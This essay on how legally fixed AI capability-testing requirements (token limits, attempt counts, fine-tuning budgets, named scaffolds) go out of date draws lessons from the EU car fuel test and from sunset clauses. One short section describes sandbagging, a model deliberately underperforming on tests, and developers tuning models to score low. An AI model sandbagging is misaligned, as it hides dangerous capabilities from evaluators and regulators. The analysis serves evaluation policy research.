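An attempt at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Ten such attempts at a task would cost about $100, and 200 would cost about $2,000. Many attackers could pay that for a single valuable target, but a tester has to pay it for every task in the set, which gives companies a reason to set low limits.

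*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of subjects, testing up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. The researchers used one simple type of scaffold and much larger token limits than usual. Models could submit more than one answer, and a task counted as solved if any of them was correct. On five of the benchmarks, the researchers measured the average gain over results at the highest token limits that published evaluations typically allow.

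| Benchmark | Typical limit, in tokens | Limit tested | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
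| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

Models varied widely around the averages for the first two benchmarks, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The results still suggest that the benefit of a higher limit depends on the type of task. On software tasks, the usual limits were already high, and raising them further helped little. In medicine, a very small limit was enough. On the hacking puzzles, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at 50 million tokens.

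The gain from raising a token limit also depends on the starting limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on software tasks when the limit rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. This is consistent with the small gains in the table, which start from higher limits. A law that fixed the limit at 1 million tokens for every subject would allow more than medicine needs and too few for software.

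Newer models are held back more by a low token limit. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models in the study stopped improving early as the limit rose, while later models generally kept improving. In AISI's hacking tests, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task the best models could complete with 80% reliability from about two hours to about 14 hours, measured by the time a human expert would need.

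Extra tokens also help more when the model can find out whether it has succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the testers told the model whether each answer was right, and 9 points when they didn't. An attacker who breaks into a system knows at once, but someone following a model's laboratory instructions may wait weeks to learn whether they worked. A test that gives immediate feedback would therefore overstate what the model could do for the person in the laboratory.

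*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that AISI caps attempts at 2.5 million tokens when it tracks progress over time. The fixed cap keeps models comparable but, as AISI acknowledges, understates what they can do. To handle this trade-off between comparable and complete scores, discussed in the case for a fixed method, AISI also runs separate tests with up to 100 million tokens.

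### 500 GPU-hours of fine-tuning

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to measure how much fine-tuning and other methods improve a model that has already been trained. They estimated how much computation the original training would have needed to produce the same gain. For most of the methods they reviewed, it would have needed more than five times as much, and for some more than twenty times. They took their figures from other papers and described each one as rough. Many of the methods used prompting or choosing between answers, without any fine-tuning.

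Methods that needed fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the computation that trained GPT-4, so 1% would be $500,000. Wei and colleagues put the cost of eight GPU-hours in 2025 at just under $36, or about $4.50 per GPU-hour. At that price, the 500 GPU-hours in the invented clause would cost about $2,250, which is less than 0.005% of the GPT-4 figure. The comparison mixes prices from different years, but the clause requires very little compared with what serious developers spend.

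A small amount of compute can still improve an agent substantially. Wei and colleagues gave a hypothetical attacker eight GPU-hours to improve an agent built on an openly available model with 32 billion parameters. The agent initially scored 58% on 36 InterCode-CTF puzzles. The best approach, having the model revise its own prompt after each failure, raised the score to above 80% without any fine-tuning. Retraining the model on 33 of its own successful runs also helped, but too much retraining made its answers less varied, so it gained less from extra attempts. These results come from one model and a small set of easy puzzles, and part of the gain came from allowing several attempts.

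A large budget can also achieve little. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues tried to find the worst that someone could do with it. They trained one version of the model for biology and another for hacking, and assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of, for example, seven figures in dollars. At Wei and colleagues' price, $1 million buys about 220,000 GPU-hours, more than 400 times what the clause requires.

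The biology version improved substantially on many tests, partly because it no longer refused and partly because it had learned to use a web browser better. The hacking version improved only slightly on professional-level puzzles, and that improvement could have been chance. Other methods the team tried for hacking added at most four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues think the hacking gains were small because most of the remaining failures came from weaknesses in general skills, such as time management, on which OpenAI had already trained the model extensively.

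They also listed reasons why they might have missed something, including small training sets and simple scaffolds. More GPU-hours alone would not have fixed the small training sets, because experts have to collect the data. This makes a fine-tuning budget hard to judge. Eight hours can be enough to reveal a large gain in one model, while a budget thousands of times larger reveals almost none in another. A fixed number of hours may go out of date slowly simply because it was never closely related to the result.

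### Worn-out tests and hidden underperformance

The test itself also goes out of date, however much effort the rule requires. SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, was for a long time a standard measure of programming ability, and elicitation made a large difference to scores. Starace cites a result by Pimpale and colleagues (2025) in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% with light elicitation and 62% with more. In February 2026, OpenAI declared that the benchmark had lost its value, according to *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

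Remembered answers make a model look more capable than it is, and faulty tests make it look less capable. When CORE-Bench's developers checked Opus 4.5's answers by hand, they found eight tasks on which the automatic grading had wrongly failed it, and they dropped another task that had become impossible. Its score rose from 78% to 95% with no change in elicitation. Nobody had noticed most of these errors when the best agents scored about 20%, because agents that weak rarely reached the point where the errors mattered.

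A test can also become too easy. The longest hacking task in AISI's tracking set takes an expert 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt, even with the 2.5-million-token cap. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Even if a law required perfect elicitation on such a test, regulators would learn nothing more about the best models.

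A model may also deliberately underperform, which is called sandbagging. If it did so on every attempt, extra attempts would not help much, because they would no longer be independent. Fine-tuning might remove the behaviour, but testers who don't know it is there can't tell whether 500 GPU-hours were enough to remove it.

### How many months does each requirement last?

A token limit is the easiest of these requirements to put a number on. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs for a task grows with the time a human expert would take, raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of hacking task that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. These figures imply that the tokens needed to test the best models double every 4.7 to 6.7 months. Within seven months, a limit that is only just sufficient today would cover about half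 of what is needed. A limit set at ten times the present need would last 16 to 22 months.

The pace may now be faster. Two models that AISI tested later, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than the trend predicted, though AISI couldn't tell whether they marked a new trend. AISI also found that the trend for recent models was about 60% steeper when it allowed them 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million.

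Faster progress brings new models that may need different scaffolds, and longer tasks that need more tokens. If hacking ability improved at twice the rate AISI estimated in February, the limit with a tenfold margin would last only 8 to 11 months. Greater efficiency would make the limit last longer. McFadyen and colleagues found that, on four of six benchmarks, newer models needed fewer tokens for the tasks they could solve.

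The estimates for the other requirements are rougher. In the table below, a requirement counts as adequate until exceeding it would raise the newest models' scores on hard tasks by about ten percentage points. The ranges assume that the required number or scaffold was a good choice when the rule took effect.

| Requirement | Main cause of ageing | Estimated useful life | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
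| Named version of a scaffold | New models work better in other software | 3 to 12 months | Moderate |
| Token limit with a tenfold margin | Models can complete longer tasks | 8 to 22 months | Moderate for hacking and software, low elsewhere |
| Number of attempts | Attempts become cheaper | 6 to 24 months | Low |
| Fine-tuning budget | Computing becomes cheaper and training methods improve | 1 to 3 years | Very low |

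The lower figure for scaffolds comes from CORE-Agent, which worked well with one model but failed with another less than four months later. The upper figure allows for METR's general-purpose scaffolds, which still matched the commercial agents in early 2026. The range for attempts assumes that the price of an attempt takes between six months and two years to halve. The range for fine-tuning is little more than a guess, because the experiments gave such different results for a given budget.

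Some methods last much longer. ReAct is older than InterCode-CTF, yet both METR and McFadyen and colleagues were still using scaffolds of this kind in 2026. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents, notes that a deliberately minimal scaffold reached about 74% on SWE-bench Verified. An automated system that started with a similarly simple scaffold and kept improving it reached 72%. The benchmark's faults make the exact scores doubtful, and the two results may come from different models, but they fit METR's finding that elaborate software often adds little. A law requiring some simple loop of reasoning, acting and checking the result would probably stay useful for years as a minimum, while one requiring version 1.0 of a particular product might be out of date after the next model release.

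## Does an outdated test rule do harm, or only less good?

The invented clause mostly sets minimums, so developers can still test more. A developer who thinks ten attempts are too few can allow two hundred. Even when the clause is out of date, careless companies will at least make ten attempts where they might have made one. On this view, an old rule does less good every year but never does harm, and repealing it would help nobody.

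Testing requirements do change how companies behave. In *An FDA for AI*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examined whether the US Food and Drug Administration's approval process for medicines would suit advanced AI. They explain that a company has a reason to test more than it otherwise would when the regulator is stricter than the company itself. Five of the eight developers that the Future of Life Institute compared mentioned no elicitation methods, so without even a weak minimum, companies may sometimes do very little testing.

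Carpenter and Ezell add that such a company also has a reason to follow the regulator's specified practices more closely. As a result, some companies may follow those practices when they would otherwise have done something better. An old minimum does harm if it makes testing, or decisions based on it, worse than they would be with no rule.

### A release decision at 10 attempts and at 200

Suppose a test has 100 hacking tasks, and a developer has promised to hold back any model that can solve at least 50 of them. Its new model always solves 20 of the tasks, can never solve another 30, and solves each of the remaining 50 on 2% of its attempts. The table uses the attempts formula from the previous section and AISI's reported average cost of $10 for a long attempt at a hacking task.

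| Attempts per task | Expected score out of 100 | Attacker's cost for one target | Tester's cost for all 100 tasks | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | $10 | $1,000 | Release |
| 10 | 29 | $100 | $10,000 | Release |
| 50 | 52 | $500 | $50,000 | Hold back |
| 200 | 69 | $2,000 | $200,000 | Hold back |

With the ten attempts the clause requires, the model is well below the threshold, and the developer releases it. The model crosses the threshold at 46 attempts, which cost $460. An attacker with $2,000 to spend on one valuable target can make 200 attempts, which puts the model well above the threshold.

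Whether the clause did harm depends on what the developer would have done without it. A developer that would have made one attempt per task would have released the model anyway, so the clause made no difference to the decision. But if the developer would have made 50 attempts and held the model back, and its managers decide that ten are enough because the law requires ten, the clause has caused the release of a model that the company would otherwise have judged dangerous.

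A careful tester could see the problem even at ten attempts. The model would solve about nine of the 29 solved tasks only once or twice in ten tries, which suggests that it would solve more tasks with more attempts. The clause doesn't require anyone to check this. A duty to report how often the model solved each task would add almost no work and would let outsiders see the problem too.

### How a minimum can make testing worse

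The most direct danger is that people read a pass as evidence of safety. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that developers' safety plans rest on an unstated assumption that if testers can't get a model to do well on the test tasks, it probably lacks the dangerous ability and is safe to release. They warn that evaluations can give a "false sense of security" when nobody has justified that assumption. The danger is greatest when the person relying on the result, such as a minister, a customer or a busy regulator, didn't run the test. It grows if the law also shields compliant developers from liability, because they then have less reason to look further.

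Barnett and Thiergart would require developers to publish and justify their assumptions, including the assumption that they elicited the model's abilities adequately. Outside experts would review these assumptions, and development would stop if the justification was inadequate. As a milder precaution, the regulator could use the required test to fail models but never to clear them.

An old requirement can also use up staff and computing time. The fine-tuning in the invented clause needs little of either, but somebody has to keep version 1.0 of the scaffold running, connect each new model to it and track down the spurious failures. Carpenter and Ezell note that the main cost of approval regulation is the required experiments, and that the agency's decision costs much less. A large developer can probably absorb the extra work, but a small evaluation team with three weeks before a release may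 have to drop its better test to finish the compulsory one. The law could avoid this by letting a company use a different test if it shows that the test elicits at least as much capability.

A rule can therefore go out of date by requiring too much as well as too little. Suppose a legislature, worried by the table above, requires 200 attempts at every task, and a later model solves all 100 tasks on its first attempt. The developer still has to make the other 19,900 attempts, at a cost of $199,000, even though it already knows the model can do the tasks. Letting testers stop after the first success would remove most of this waste, although they would still make 200 attempts at any task that a fault in the test had made impossible.

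A third effect, which takes longer to appear, is that the rule becomes harder to change. Testing companies and auditors write software for the method the rule names, train people in it and build checklists around it. After a few years they have a reason to resist a change, and fewer of their staff know the newer methods. Danger thresholds also come to depend on the old test, since a score of 50 on one scaffold may correspond to 65 on another. Running the old and new methods side by side for a while before dropping the old one would make the change easier.

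Developers can also tune their models to a test they know. A company that wants a low score could train a model to refuse questions in the test's format, or to perform badly in version 1.0 of the scaffold. A score could also fall by accident, if training a model to work well in the developer's own software makes it worse in an older scaffold, as may have happened with Opus 4.5 and CORE-Agent. Tuning matters most when the test is public, the stakes are high and changing the score is easier than changing the model. Unpublished tasks, and outside testers who can choose their own methods, would make tuning harder.

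All this is inference, because none of the AI laws considered earlier sets fixed methods for eliciting dangerous capabilities. Evidence of what happens when a fixed test stays in force too long has to come from another industry.

### The European car test

For decades, the European Union measured the fuel consumption of new cars with a laboratory test called the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). A car ran on rollers while its driver followed a set pattern of speeds. The first version, from the 1960s and 1970s, measured air pollutants and covered only city driving up to 50 km/h. In the 1990s the EU added a faster part, which reached 120 km/h for 11 seconds.

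*The WLTP* (Mock, Kühlwein and colleagues, 2014) points out that when this cycle was introduced, nobody was testing cars for carbon dioxide (CO2), which is almost directly proportional to the fuel a car burns. In 2009 the EU set binding CO2 targets, backed by fines and measured with the same test. A United Nations working group had decided in 2007 to develop a replacement, the Worldwide Harmonized Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP). The EU began using it for new models in September 2017, ten years after that decision.

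Meanwhile, the gap between the official figures and what drivers experienced grew. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research non-profit, has tracked this gap since 2012. Its most complete study of the old test, *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019), combined records from about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. The gap is the percentage by which real emissions exceed the official value, so a gap of 39% means that a car burns 39% more fuel than its official figure.

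| Year of car | Official test | Gap in drivers' records on the German website Spritmonitor | Gap in wider data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | NEDC | 7% | 8% |
| 2011 | NEDC | 24% | – |
| 2014 | NEDC | 37% | 40% |
| 2017 | NEDC | 37% | 39% |
| 2018 | WLTP | 8% | – |
| 2021 | WLTP | 11% | 18% |
| 2023 | WLTP | 12% | 19% |

The wider data for the old test combine drivers' records, company fuel cards and test drives. Those for the new test come from fuel meters inside the cars, and the figures leave out plug-in hybrids. ICCT's editions sometimes differ by a few points for the same year, so small differences in the table mean little.

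### Was the cycle old, or were the carmakers exploiting it?

The outdated driving pattern explains little of the gap by itself. Mock and colleagues used tests by the German motoring club ADAC, which had run 378 cars on both the old and the new cycle. After correcting for differences in how ADAC ran the two, they found that petrol cars emitted 2.7% less on the new cycle than on the old one, and diesel cars 1.4% less, so changing the driving pattern alone would not have narrowed the gap. The new cycle is faster, but it's also about twice as long, so the extra fuel that a cold engine burns counts for less.

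Test conditions other than the driving pattern changed the results. *Vehicle emissions testing*, by the UK's Committee on Climate Change (2015), described how the rules allowed manufacturers to bake or shave the tyres to reduce friction, remove heavy equipment such as the stereo and switch off the air conditioning.

*From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Zacharof and colleagues, 2015) put the gap for private cars in 2014 at about 35% and broke it down by cause. It attributed about a quarter of the gap to flexibility in measuring a car's air and rolling resistance, and more than half to flexibility in the laboratory test itself. About a tenth came from technology that the test cycle favoured. For example, cars stood still for 24% of the test, which favoured systems that switch off the engine when the car stops. Another tenth came from equipment that the test left out. On this account, exploiting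 the test's tolerances explains around three quarters of the gap, and the old cycle perhaps a tenth.

*Supporting analysis on real-world light-duty vehicle CO2 emissions* (Ligterink, Smokers and colleagues, 2016), a study for the European Commission, divided the causes differently. It found four of similar size: the conditions in which people drive, the equipment that the test leaves out, optimised testing, and technology suited to the test. That puts exploitation at about a quarter. Two ICCT researchers, Peter Mock and Uwe Tietge, worked on both studies, so rivalry between research groups can't fully explain the disagreement. The causes interact, and the share assigned to each depends partly on the method.

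The two studies agree more closely on why the gap grew. Ligterink and colleagues concluded that only optimised testing and test-specific technology had increased since 2007, and both were carmakers' responses to the test. The timing fits this explanation too. The gap widened faster as the binding targets arrived, jumped when carmakers introduced new versions of their models, and levelled off after they had met the 2015 target. Tietge and colleagues give other possible reasons for the levelling-off, including closer public scrutiny and falling sales of diesel cars. Still, the main lesson for the invented clause is that a fixed test can go out of date because companies have a reason to do well on it, even if nothing else changes.

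### Did the old test do harm?

Cars did become cleaner. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values*, estimate that average CO2 emissions on the road fell by 12% between 2009 and 2020, while the official figure fell by 26%. Some of the real improvement might have happened without targets, but if the targets caused any of it, the outdated test still did some good for the climate.

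It also harmed people who trusted its results. By 2017 the average buyer of a new car was spending about €400 a year more on fuel than the official figure implied. Many governments based vehicle taxes on the same figure, and Tietge and colleagues cite an estimate that 11 countries lost about €10 billion in revenue as a result in 2016. Manufacturers that wanted to report realistic values were at a disadvantage against those that didn't. Without an official figure, buyers and tax offices would have had less information, but they would also have been less likely to trust a wrong number.

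Replacing the test was awkward because the EU had written its targets around the old one. The target for 2020–2021 was 95 grams of CO2 per kilometre on the NEDC. Mock and colleagues calculated that the equivalent on the WLTP was 100 to 102 grams, counting only the intended differences between the tests. *From NEDC to WLTP* (Tsiakmakis, Fontaras and colleagues, 2017), from the Commission's own research centre, estimated a much larger difference in practice. It put WLTP results 21% higher on average for ordinary combustion cars, which would turn 95 grams into about 115. ICCT warned that a generous conversion would reward carmakers for having exploited the old test. A regulator that replaced version 1.0 of a scaffold would have the same problem with any danger threshold based on that version.

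### The gap under the new test

The replacement test worked at first. For cars registered in 2018, Díaz and colleagues found a gap of 30% against NEDC values and only 8% against WLTP values. ICCT had expected a 23% gap under the new test in 2020, so for ordinary cars the test has done better than forecast. The gap has grown slowly since 2018, but the Spritmonitor records suggest that it stopped growing in 2024.

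The gap is much larger for plug-in hybrids, whose real emissions were 265% above the official value for cars registered in 2021 and 401% above it for those registered in 2023. The main reason is that the rule's utility factor, the share of distance it assumes people drive on electricity, is far too high. Including plug-in hybrids raises the average gap for 2021–2023 from 18% to 47%.

Even a number widely known to be wrong can be hard to change once an industry has built products around it. The EU adjusted the utility factor in 2025 and plans another correction for 2027, but *ICCT PHEVs emit 5 times more CO2 in real world conditions* (newmobility.news, 2026) reports that a preliminary draft in the European Parliament would suspend future corrections.

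Since 2021 new cars have had to carry the fuel meters that produced these figures, so the EU can now compare test results with fuel use on the road. Ligterink and colleagues had recommended such monitoring because they concluded that no test procedure could represent real driving by itself.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Any driver can compare a car's advertised fuel consumption with their petrol receipts, and ICCT could find the gap by collecting a million such comparisons. AI testing has no comparable check. If a test understates how much a model could help someone build a weapon, the first clear evidence may be an attack. Carpenter and Ezell note that medicines regulators usually know which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and have data on how often they occur, while for advanced AI regulators often know neither. An outdated AI test could therefore mislead people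 for longer than the car test did, relative to how fast the technology changes.

The damage from the car test grew gradually as the test understated emissions by a little more each year, whereas a release decision depends on a threshold, so an error of twenty points may change nothing or may put a dangerous model on the market. In the numerical case above, the developer would have made the right decision after testing with 10 attempts if the model could never solve more than its 20 easy tasks, however many attempts it was given.

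The comparison makes the invented clause look worse than it is in one respect. The NEDC result was the official figure, so a carmaker that ran a more realistic test still had to report the NEDC figure and pay any fines based on it. An AI developer can run a stronger test than the clause requires and act on the result. How much protection this gives depends on whether the developer wants to know what a stronger test would show.

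## Can a sunset clause keep a testing rule current?

The European car test stayed in force for decades partly because keeping it required no decision. A *sunset clause* changes that by making a law, or part of one, expire on a set date unless somebody renews it. Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022) distinguish clauses that take effect automatically from those that depend on a vote of the legislature. A *review clause* also sets a date, but only for re-examining the law, so the old rule stays in force if nobody acts.

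Suppose the legislature sets the invented clause to expire three years after it takes effect. During those years, somebody collects evidence on whether stronger testing would have found more capabilities. Before the clause expires, the legislature decides whether to renew it unchanged, renew it with new numbers, or let it lapse.

The easiest part of a sunset clause to neglect is the evidence for deciding whether to renew the rule. A developer that follows the testing rule exactly has records of what its models did in 10 attempts with version 1.0 of the scaffold, but these don't show what 200 attempts with better software would have found. The law would have to require that comparison. For example, a government testing body could test a few models each year using both methods and publish the difference in results.

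### What should expire?

*Effectiveness of sunset legislation and review clauses* (Wegrich, Shergold and colleagues, 2005) notes that sunset provisions can end a regulation, a programme or a whole agency. For a testing rule, the legislature must choose whether the whole duty to test expires or only a number or method. If the whole duty expires, a developer can release its next model without testing it, which is a drastic way to deal with an outdated scaffold. If only the words "version 1.0" expire, the developer must still fine-tune the model and allow 10 attempts, but the law must specify which software to use instead.

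A sunset clause can also be tied to a condition instead of a date. *A Framework for Conditional Sunset Clauses* (Gangur, 2025) distinguishes the two types and classifies conditional clauses mainly by how much legal certainty they leave. For example, a requirement to use a named scaffold could expire when a government testing body finds that another scaffold raises new models' scores by ten percentage points. Such a clause would track how the method ages more closely than a date could. But companies couldn't plan for the expiry, and they would have a reason to dispute the finding.

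A draft bill in the US House of Representatives has an expiry date with a different purpose. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the draft, which its sponsors released for comment in June as the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but only for three years. This limits how long Congress can take power away from the states without voting again, and would not keep a test up to date. If Congress did nothing, the states would get that power back and companies might face more regulation, whereas companies would face less if Congress let the invented clause expire.

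### The arithmetic of age

Suppose a rule takes effect L months after its drafters choose a testing method, and then lasts T months. The method is L months old on the rule's first day and L + T months old on its last, so its average age while the rule is in force is L + T/2 months.

With L = 6 and T = 36, the method is between 6 and 42 months old, and 24 months old on average. Cutting the term to T = 12 lowers the range to 6 to 18 months and the average to 12 months.

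Whether that is recent enough depends on how long the method stays useful. If it stays useful for U months after the drafters choose it, the rule is up to date for the first U − L months of its term. The table applies this to the earlier estimates of useful life, with L = 6.

| Requirement | Estimated useful life | Share of a three-year term when up to date | Share of a one-year term when up to date |
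|---|---|---|---|
| Named version of a scaffold | 3 to 12 months | 0–17% | 0–50% |
| Token limit with a tenfold margin | 8 to 22 months | 6–44% | 17–100% |
| Number of attempts | 6 to 24 months | 0–50% | 0–100% |
| Fine-tuning budget | 1 to 3 years | 17–83% | 50–100% |

A three-year sunset is too long for every requirement in the table, even on the most favourable estimates. A one-year sunset might be short enough for the amounts. A named scaffold would still be out of date for at least half the year, so a better rule would not name one.

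These figures assume that the legislature chooses new methods at each renewal. If it only changes the date, the method keeps ageing. A one-year rule that the legislature renews twice without other changes ends up with a method 42 months old, the same age as under a three-year rule.

A short term also gives drafters less time to learn from the current version. They have to choose the next version's methods L months before the current one expires, so they have at most T − L months of experience with it. That is 30 months under the three-year term but only six under the one-year term. Under a six-month term, they would have to choose the next version's methods on the day the current version took effect.

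Six months is also optimistic for a legislature. The European Union began using its new car test ten years after a United Nations group decided to develop one. If L were 24 months, even a one-year rule would rely on methods between two and three years old. A sunset clause limits T, but it can shorten L only by putting pressure on the drafters.

### The case for temporary law

Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, says that an "overwhelming portion" of the statutes the US Congress passes is temporary, and thinks temporary laws suit newly recognised risks especially well. Legislators know little about a new risk at first, and an expiry date gives their successors an occasion to use what they have learned since. It also lets a legislature try a policy without committing to it permanently.

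Gersen traces part of this argument to Alexander Hamilton, who defended the US Constitution's rule that Congress may fund the army for only two years at a time. Hamilton expected the limit to make legislators reconsider whether they needed an army and vote on it in front of their constituents.

Another early argument for setting an expiry date came from Elbridge Gerry, who said in the first Congress that without one, the president or a single house could keep a law in force by blocking its repeal. Auditors and testing companies might similarly resist changes to a testing rule. With a sunset clause, they would have to win a vote to keep the old method.

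Expiry dates make the law less predictable for companies, but Ranchordás (2015) argues in *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* that some temporary uncertainty may be necessary, because laws that can't adapt as society changes won't provide much certainty in the long run. This seems right for elicitation, since a company that complies with an outdated test can't be sure its model is safe or that a court will consider its testing adequate.

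### The case against

Kysar (2011) rejects the central claim that sunset provisions tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Gersen also points out that a temporary law may be easier to pass than a permanent one, and that legislators may examine it less closely at renewal. If both are true, a series of temporary laws could keep a bad policy going longer than a single permanent law would.

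Evidence from a trial period can also be poor. In *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes*, Ranchordás (2021) criticises the design of many experimental rules because it limits their internal validity. This makes it harder to know whether a result was caused by the rule itself. Suppose dangerous-capability scores rise while the hypothetical clause is in force. Unless someone has also tested the same models by other methods, the legislature can't tell whether the clause was working well or missing even larger increases. In an article on technologies such as driverless cars, Ranchordás argues that regulators should sometimes wait for more information before making even temporary rules.

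Ginsburg et al. list two other drawbacks of temporary law: people may have to adjust to new rules more than once, and the law may be of lower quality. For a testing rule, adjusting would include connecting models to new software and converting danger thresholds every year. Quality seems likely to suffer if drafters take less care over numbers they expect to replace soon.

Each expiry also gives lobbyists another opportunity. AI developers are few and wealthy, and some would rather not test. If the whole duty had a sunset clause, they could end it by delaying the vote to renew it, instead of having to persuade the legislature to repeal it.

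### What legislatures do when the date arrives

In the foreword to the report by Molloy and colleagues, the political scientist Philip Norton calls sunset clauses an "under-researched" subject. Gersen mentions three prominent American laws that Congress had treated differently by 2007. It had extended President George W. Bush's tax cuts but had not yet made them permanent. It renewed the USA PATRIOT Act, an anti-terrorism law, for three months in late 2005, then renewed most of its provisions in March 2006. It let a ban on certain assault weapons lapse after ten years, although some members had proposed making it permanent.

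Of these examples, the PATRIOT Act best supports the case for sunset clauses, because its 2006 renewal added privacy protections, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Vermeule on Emergency Lawmaking* notes. But three laws are too few to show how often legislatures revise a law at expiry, renew it unchanged or let it end, and Gersen himself says controversial cases like these are only a small part of the story. Two newer laws provide better evidence of what happens when lawmakers miss an expiry date.

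#### A law that nearly everyone wanted to keep

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats with the government or each other. Congress did not renew it before it expired at the end of September 2025, when a budget dispute shut down the government. Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Threat Information-Sharing Law Lapses as Shutdown Begins* (2025) reported that companies had lost this protection.

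Congress restored the law six weeks later, on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026 (Inside Privacy, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*). The law then expired again. On 3 February, President Trump signed another renewal, which lasted until 30 September (Orrick, *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill*, 2026) and applied retroactively to the original expiry date (Wiley Connect, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026). A stopgap funding bill then moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

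The law has supporters in both parties and in industry. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks, utilities and other businesses have asked Congress to renew it through 2035. The House draft on AI would also renew it through 2035. The main obstacle is one committee chair, Senator Rand Paul. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that he won't support a long renewal without an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Gerry worried that one house could block a repeal, but a sunset clause lets even one senator hold up a renewal. A duty to test AI models would have less industry support than CISA 2015 has, so it could be even harder to renew.

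The repeated deadlines haven't kept the law up to date either. The February renewal changed only the expiration date, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that the law should have new definitions for threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies an AI model's abilities by training another model on its answers. He wants Congress to renew the law unchanged for a moderate period first, to give lawmakers time to write the update.

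The practical damage seems modest so far. Daniel hasn't seen "too much change" in information sharing, though he thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged newcomers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) warns that companies struggle to know whether they can rely on the law. A gap in a testing duty could do more harm, because companies often benefit from sharing threat information, while testing costs them money and may delay a product. Congress could also restore legal protection retroactively, but it couldn't undo the release of a dangerous model that a developer hadn't tested.

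#### A temporary law waiting for a permanent one

EU law protects the confidentiality of private messages. In 2021 the EU made a temporary exception, known as the ePrivacy derogation, that let messaging services voluntarily scan for child sexual abuse material. The exception was supposed to last until a permanent law was ready. The European Commission proposed that law in May 2022, and the Parliament and Council were still negotiating it in July 2026, according to *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026). They had already extended the exception once, in 2024, until 3 April 2026.

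The Commission asked for two more years. According to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online*, the Parliament voted by 458 to 103 in March 2026 for a shorter extension and wanted a narrower scope. The Council, which represents the national governments, supported the Commission's text without changes. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026) reported that talks had broken down and predicted a legal vacuum. The Parliament then rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, according to its later statement, and the exception expired.

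The EU brought the derogation back in July, after almost four months. This time, stopping it required a majority of all members, including those who were absent. The European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive* records 314 votes for rejecting the Council's text and 276 against, which fell short of that majority. More of the voting members opposed the measure than supported it in both March and July, but it ended after the March vote and returned after the July one. Gersen writes that temporary and permanent laws differ only in their "default rules", and here the default determined the outcome.

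The lapse led to a revised version that excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read, and runs until 3 April 2028, according to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026). The threat of expiry can therefore help one side win changes. But that dispute was about privacy, as was the one over the PATRIOT Act. Legislators have less reason to fight over whether to raise a test's required attempts from 10 to 50, so a deadline may not make them consider it.

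### When the replacement already exists

FIPS 140-2, a US standard for encryption hardware and software, ended in a more orderly way. Federal agencies need encryption products certified by a programme run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* reports that the successor, FIPS 140-3, was approved in March 2019. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2020) announced that the programme would accept products under the new version from September 2020 and move the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to a historical list on 21 September 2026.

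Manufacturers therefore had six years' notice and could apply for certification under the new version throughout that time. *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) describes how the old certificates moved to historical status on the planned date. Agencies could no longer rely on them for new systems. The requirement to use certified encryption never lapsed, and no legislature had to vote.

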